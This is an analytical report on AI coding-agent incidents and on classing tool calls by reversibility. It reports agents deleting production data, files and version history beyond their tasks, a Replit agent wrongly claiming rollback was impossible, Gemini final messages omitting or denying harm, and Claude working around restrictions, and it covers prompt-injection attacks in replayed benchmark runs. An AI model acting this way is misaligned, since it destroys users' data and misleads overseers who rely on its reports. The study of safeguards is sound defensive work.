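| Abdelwahab | Customer has all its data back |

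Railway had an interest in reporting a full recovery, but Crane, who had publicly attacked the company two days earlier, also confirmed that it had recovered the data. Accounts of permanent loss are probably based on his first post. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (August 2026) describes what appears to be the same incident and still states that the backups could not be recovered.

The data was recovered, but only Railway could restore the volume, and the rental businesses had already spent a Saturday working without their records. The recovery was therefore not exact restoration in Waghmare and Sufi's sense, and the deletion was irreversible for the agent.

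### An assumption about one volume

If the incident is read as replanning, the credential mismatch was the unexpected outcome and the deletion was part of the new plan. The assumed outcome was that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This has to be inferred from what the agent did, whereas FF-Replan's assumed outcomes can be read from its determinization. The inference is reasonable because deleting production data would be a strange way to repair a test environment.

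It is unclear how the assumption failed. LatestLY reports that the agent deleted a shared storage volume. Crane's post mentions sharing only in the agent's later explanation, which says the agent had not checked for it. If the two environments shared a volume, the agent deleted the one it intended to but was wrong about what else used it. Otherwise, it sent the wrong identifier. Looking up which services used the volume would probably have exposed either mistake.

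A formal description of the deletion would have listed the existence of the production data among the facts the action makes false. But nothing would have kept FF from including the action in a plan unless the goal or a later step depended on that data.

### Damage that leaves the goal within reach

If the agent's goal was only to get the staging environment working, losing the production database would not necessarily lower V, the chance of reaching that goal. If staging used the same volume, it lost its data too, but developers can usually recreate test data. A system that replans only when its goal is threatened could therefore have continued without replanning. Railway had accepted the request, so there was no error message to prompt a new plan either. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab reports whether the agent finished its task.

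This is the problem of Ana's deleted contract on a larger scale. One response is to add to the goal the condition that the production data must still exist. After the deletion, V would be 0, because the agent had no means of restoring the data itself. But the agent would discover this only if it looked at the production database afterwards. To prevent the harm, it has to consider the condition before it acts.

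Suppose that deleting and rebuilding the volume would fix staging 90% of the time, and that asking Crane for the right credentials would work 80% of the time, because he might not answer. If the only goal is to fix staging, deletion is better. If the production data must also survive, and there is a 20% chance that it is on the volume, deletion succeeds 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time, so asking is better. An agent that assumes the volume belongs to staging never makes this comparison.

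Even the wider goal understates the danger, because under it losing the database counts as no worse than leaving the staging task unfinished. If losing the database is 500 times as bad, raising the chance of fixing staging by 10 percentage points justifies at most a 0.02% risk of losing the database (0.1/500).

### The "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It added, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this answer as the agent "on the record", and many headlines repeated it.

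The text is poor evidence of the agent's reasons. A language model wrote it after the deletion, in response to an angry customer's question, and would probably have written something plausible whatever the cause. Someone with a log could check some of its statements, such as the one about whether the agent had read Railway's documentation, but not its account of why the agent acted.

The confession is also overstated. One of the rules it quotes forbids destructive "git commands", which change a project's version history. A request to delete a storage volume is not a git command, so the agent did not break that rule as worded, though it may have violated its intent.

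In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported incidents as simulations and ignored what the agents wrote about their own actions. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions, the final message from Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm. Opus 4.6 admitted to everything, but a model generates an admission in the same way as a denial.

### What made the deletion possible

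The most direct explanation for the deletion is the model's own decision. It could have stopped and reported the credential problem, and no instruction called for a deletion. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for a later model, reports destructive-action rates of 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6 and 18% to 25% for the later model in coding tests that supplied part of the model's output in advance. The risk of a destructive action can therefore depend on which model is used.

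*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the incident partly to an instruction that did not restrict the agent to staging. This is hard to judge because Crane doesn't quote his instruction. The paper's experiments do show that agents often guess when instructions are vague, and that signs of wider or irreversible consequences barely reduced the agents' willingness to act.

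Crane blames Cursor for relying on written rules and Railway for a token that could do far more than he intended. He writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited to one environment. Abdelwahab disagrees and lists narrower types of token, but concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the right choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have blocked the deletion, but web domains usually belong to the production site, and a token limited to production might not have blocked it. The token therefore needed a limit on the actions it could perform as well as the environments it could reach.

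Others blamed Crane, and Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that much of the online reaction went against him. On Railway's forum, a user replying to sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* criticized Crane for leaving a powerful token in "a random file". The criticism is fair, although Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do.

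The missing confirmation step had already affected another customer. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another thread on the forum, the customer reported deleting the wrong production volume on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Deletions made through Railway's dashboard could be undone within 48 hours. The hazard was therefore not specific to PocketOS's agent. A confirmation step would have helped only if the agent could not complete it alone, which is why some developers require a person's approval for destructive calls.

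Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API. With that delay, PocketOS could have reversed the deletion within minutes of noticing it, although the agent's mistake and the resulting disruption would still have occurred.

The loss looked permanent because the customer's backups also appeared to be gone. Railway's *Backups* describes daily copies that customers can restore, but Crane quotes a warning elsewhere in the documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion made the customer's backups "look unavailable". If PocketOS had been able to reach a copy that the token gave no access to, it would have avoided most of the weekend's trouble.

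Experiments by Wang and colleagues offer some support for putting more weight on the surroundings than on the model. Differences between the simulated incidents explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between the five models explained only 2%. But the 2% does not include weaknesses that all five models share, so a much more careful model might still have avoided the harm. Written rules did little to prevent harm, and the rate was still 67% to 80% when the user's message repeated the rule, in simulations chosen because the models had often failed them. Adding a note after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence reduced the rate to at most 62% for every model, and to 1 in 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

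### Replit and the September file deletions

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to change anything. According to Vanlightly, the agent then told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. The agent had mistaken a recoverable failure for an irreversible one, and the data would have stayed lost if Lemkin had followed its advice.

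Wang and colleagues rebuilt the Replit incident as a project whose tests wiped a database shared with the live site. Current models deleted the live records in about half of the sessions, but in none of the 15 sessions where the tests used a temporary database. In three sessions each with the commercial tools Codex and Claude Code, the models asked for permission first and no records were lost. The simulation shows that a shared database can cause such a deletion, but not that this is what happened at Replit.

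In a September 2026 case described in Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a developer asked Claude Code for eleven software fixes, the last of which required a new test copy of the project and no changes to live data. The agent wrote a script to delete the old test copy and, as a precaution, made it skip symbolic links, which point to files elsewhere. But the old copy also contained 614 junctions, a different kind of Windows link, and the script followed them into the live project. It deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, of which only 7,332 belonged to the test copy. It also destroyed much of the project's local version history, which the developer might otherwise have used to restore the files.

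*'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes how this agent noticed the damage and reported it. It may have done so because the developer had explicitly ruled out changes to live data, so the harm was also a failure of the task. The evidence is thin, since the story comes from a Reddit post that the first report, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, describes as "now-deleted".

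Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases where Claude took unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

### How often this happens

Wang and colleagues studied 199 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 72 caused harm outside tests and demonstrations, and 62 of the 72 involved no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases. The total rose from 63 incidents in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026, but wider use of agents and greater press interest could both have contributed. The catalog also favors incidents that people are likely to write about, such as a nine-second deletion followed by a written confession, and may miss cases where a company quietly restores a backup.

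In tests by Ji and colleagues, agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. These figures are not a real-world rate, because the researchers deliberately made most of the instructions vague and switched off requests for confirmation. Estimating a real-world rate would also require knowing how often agents had similar access to production data and did no harm, which cannot be learned from incident reports.

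## Sorting tool calls by whether they can be undone

A developer can make an agent stop before certain actions without relying on the model to notice the danger. For example, Waghmare and Sufi's software sorts each tool call by how far the agent could undo its effects. By default, it asks a person for approval unless the call changes nothing or the agent could restore the earlier state exactly.

### Five classes

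The examples below come from tools for databases and for Git, which records a project's version history. A Git commit adds a snapshot to that history, and the staging area holds the changes chosen for the next commit.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing | Show the staged changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Make a commit | Act, then notify |
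| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Create a database table | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clear the staging area | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can reverse the effect or make up for it | Run a query that changes a database | Never act without authorization |

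A call belongs in R1 only if it meets the three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the old state, the authority to write it back, and no outside observer. If Ana's agent edits a private itinerary in a folder that keeps old versions, the edit is in R1. If the agent logs a change to her hotel booking but the hotel has to reverse it, the change meets only the first condition. Emailing the itinerary to the hotel is in R4, even if the agent can delete the message afterward.

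The software classifies each tool by its most serious effect, then lowers the class for specific safe uses. It puts unfamiliar tools in R4. A developer can also lower the class of some actions, such as editing a private file, by having the system save a copy first. If the copy fails, the original class applies.

### Tools and calls

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 62.1% of the tools in R0, 5.8% in R1, 3.4% in R2, 7.3% in R3 and 21.5% in R4.

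Most of the tools change nothing, which may explain why retrying usually does no harm. But 115 of the 203 tools that do change something are in R4, so an agent's mistakes may become permanent as soon as it starts using tools that make changes.

An agent might search fifty times and pay once, so the share of its tools with reversible effects may differ from the share of its calls with reversible effects. *Revisable by Design* overlooks this. It defines a task's reversibility ratio, ρ, as the share of available tools that have no effects or whose effects can be undone exactly. It then states that a run of n actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n actions that are costly or impossible to undo, which would hold if agents used every tool equally often. In one of the paper's runs, ρ was 0.25, so the formula gives at least 6.75 such actions in the first nine steps, but the agent had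 taken only one.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, of which only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude assigned these labels, often without seeing the wider system, and almost half of the calls were for software engineering. The definition of irreversible also differs from R4, so the comparison with 21.5% is rough, but the gap is very large.

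Even when irreversible calls are rare, a long task can easily include one. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 calls would have about a 55% chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of including at least one. In practice, irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so many runs would have none and others several.

### A test on recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi tested when their rule would require approval by applying it to 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. The runs came from a benchmark that simulates customer service and another that hides an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads. An attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of these the researchers could identify the action responsible.

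The tested version also tracks what the agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, a call that could send data outside needs approval unless the developer has cleared the destination.

| Rule for asking | Attack actions caught, of 29 | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before any action that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Five classes, with tracking | 29 | 1,904 |
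| The same, but web reading counts as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

Fetching a web page can leak private data even though it looks like reading, because the address an agent requests can carry that data to whoever runs the site. The full rule therefore treats each fetch as a possible leak, and all 11 extra cases depend on that choice. Without it, the five classes catch no more attack actions than a rule that asks before every write, and they ask only four fewer times. The test supports watching web requests, but it gives little reason to prefer five classes to two.

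The replay also can't show what would have happened after a pause, because nobody answered the requests. It measures protection against attackers, but most of the harmful incidents in the catalog by Wang, Alam and colleagues involved no attacker.

### Disagreement about the labels

How well the rule works depends on its labels, which Waghmare and Sufi drafted with AI assistance. Sufi later reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. The new ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. For 139 of the ratings, Sufi approved an AI system's suggestions in batches, so the review was not an independent check.

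The match rate of 51% understates agreement across the whole registry, because the sample included every tool from the small R1 and R2 classes. Weighting each class by its size raises the figure to about 74%. But disagreement was greatest in R1, where it affects what an agent may do without approval. Sufi moved 30 of the 31 R1 tools to classes that require approval. If those ratings are right, the registry contains almost no tools whose changes an agent can fully reverse.

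Tool developers can supply their own labels. A post on the protocol's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes four yes-or-no hints: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether an agent can safely repeat a call, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. None of the hints covers compensation, and a missing hint defaults to the cautious answer.

Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints for 481 tools into classes, and 118 of these classes differed from the registry's. For 20 tools, the hints would let an agent proceed where the registry requires approval, and for 41, the hints would require approval where the registry lets the agent proceed. A server can also give a false hint, such as describing a tool as read-only when it deletes files, so Model Context Protocol advises developers to put their real safeguards elsewhere.

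Two other systems derive the label from more basic information. *L3M* (2026) uses the kinds of effect a tool can have, and the program won't start if a tool is labelled as easier to undo than those effects allow. *POLAR* (2026) searches for actions that would reverse a call and scores them. Compensation scores less than an exact inverse because it leaves some loss. An undo with a limit, such as a free cancellation period for Ana's hotel, counts only while the limit holds. Both systems still need someone to describe the effects correctly, though one description can serve many tools.

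### Undoing can destroy later work

Undoing a mistake is also an action, and the agent assumes it will remove the mistake and nothing else. Waghmare and Sufi tested this assumption on files by adding another edit after the agent's. Each result in the table was the same for all four test files.

| Method | No later edit | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit to the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
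| Restore the saved copy | Works | Erases the later edit | Erases the later edit |
| Restore only if nothing has changed since | Works | Stops | Stops |
| Merge the versions | Works | Removes only the agent's edit | Stops |

An agent can undo the latest commit in Git by moving the branch back one commit. If a colleague has committed something since the agent did, this removes the colleague's commit from the history and leaves the agent's mistake in place. This happened in the test, although the colleague's file was still on disk.

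In a database test, the agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the agent then deleted the table to undo its work, which also deleted the other person's row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a check comparing the two would not have detected the loss.

Preparing beforehand can make an otherwise permanent change reversible. The tool for changing database records saves each change immediately, so a later rollback command does nothing. The researchers could reverse a change when they had saved the old values first, and a safeguard blocked the reversal if someone had edited the record since.

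Whether a tool call can be undone can also depend on software that the agent doesn't control. In the researchers' tests, reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three recovered text from a more elaborate editor, so no single label for "close tab" would be right in every case. The tests were small and staged, so they don't show how often such losses occur.

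### The cost of compensation

Suppose Ana's hotel will refund €270 of her €300 if she cancels. *Revisable by Design* defines compensation in a way that makes the missing €30 a cost no planner can avoid once the agent has booked the room. A better model can't recover the money, but the agent could avoid the loss by booking a refundable rate or by waiting to book until Ana has settled her dates.

The paper is about users who change their minds partway through a task. Its method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction and that the agent cannot exactly undo. The agent goes back to the point before that action, reverses or compensates for everything it has done since, and replans.

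In simulated tasks with the model DeepSeek-V3, this method scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.17 for starting from scratch and 2.78 for carrying on with the new instruction. The method discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, while starting from scratch discarded 11.41.

Part of that saving comes from the test's design. The user always changed their mind immediately after the agent's first hard-to-undo action, so the agent had at most one such action to compensate for. If a new instruction ruled out Ana's flight after the agent had also booked her room, the method would cancel the room too, even if it still suited her. Quality also varied by model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the method scored 2.07, about the same as ignoring the new instruction, which scored 2.08.

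Whether an action is compensable or permanent can be disputed. *Revisable by Design* counts a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4 because the recipient may already have read it. An agent would send Ana's emails without asking if its rule allowed actions that are easy to compensate for, but it would ask about each one under Waghmare and Sufi's rule.

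### When to ask

Asking for approval has a cost as well. Let e be the chance that an action is a mistake, m the cost of the mistake and c the cost of asking. If asking always prevents the mistake, the agent should act without asking only when

e × m < c

Suppose asking takes one minute of Ana's time. If a mistake takes two minutes to undo, the agent should act whenever the chance of a mistake is below 50%. If the mistake is permanent and as bad as losing 10,000 minutes, the agent should act only when the chance is below 0.01%. An agent can rarely estimate its own error rate that precisely, so a rule that always asks before permanent actions is nearly as good as one that weighs probabilities.

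Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that benchmarks encourage the opposite, because under most scoring an agent that guesses a missing detail sometimes gets credit, while one that pauses may get none. They want an agent to pause in three situations: when it lacks information the call requires, when it can't confirm the state it is relying on, and when it is about to make a commitment the user hasn't specifically approved. Ana's agent might not know which of two Sunday flights she wants, whether a timed-out booking went through, or whether she accepts a non-refundable fare. A label on the booking tool addresses only the third situation.

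They tested seven models on 120 simulated tasks in which the agent should pause and 24 in which the user had already given approval. The table shows two of the models.

| Safeguard | GPT-4o: paused when it should | GPT-4o: completed approved tasks | Claude Opus 4.6: paused when it should | Claude Opus 4.6: completed approved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 79% | 62% | 29% |
| Advice in the prompt | 83% | 4% | 76% | 8% |
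| A program that checks each call | 90% | 92% | 90% | 79% |

With advice alone, GPT-4o completed one of the 24 approved tasks. The checking program did much better, but some of its improvement on approved tasks may have come from an extra instruction in its prompt to go ahead if the user had already agreed. The program also spent only a few seconds confirming an uncertain state, which is too short to detect a booking that takes effect 90 seconds late.

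Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian acknowledge that someone has to write a policy for every tool. They consider this manageable for a small, fixed set but a serious burden for an organization with hundreds of different tools.

Approval also only works if the person pays attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

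Anthropic was arguing for that check, and ordinary users may be more careful than the testers, who were not working on their own projects. But if approvers rejected dangerous actions at the testers' rate, they would have stopped only about four of the 29 attack actions in Waghmare and Sufi's replay. Frequent requests to approve harmless actions may also make people less likely to notice a dangerous one.

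### What the labels add to replanning

An action that an agent can exactly undo can't create a dead end, because the agent can return to the earlier state and still reach any goal that was reachable from there. An agent that uses only R0 and R1 calls therefore faces the kind of problem that FF-Replan handles well, apart from limits on time and money. The agent can act on an assumed outcome without knowing how likely that outcome is.

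Most useful tasks need some calls from the higher classes. For example, Ana can't fly without a ticket. Sometimes the danger appears only when the agent replans. In an incident Anthropic describes, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision. Retrying the upload could have been harmless, but the new plan would have made the report public. A label on the publishing tool could have triggered the same pause without any estimate of probabilities.

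However, these labels also rely on an assumed outcome, because Waghmare and Sufi classify a call by what happens if it succeeds as requested. That would work for the PocketOS deletion, which did exactly what the agent requested, but not for the climber, because the label would describe a safe descent and leave out the fall.

The labels also don't help an agent choose between two actions in the same class. Under the rule, Ana's agent would need her approval to buy from either the airline that sometimes sells the wrong seat or the one that never does, because both purchases have the same label. A planner that looks ahead could choose the second airline if it knew the risks.
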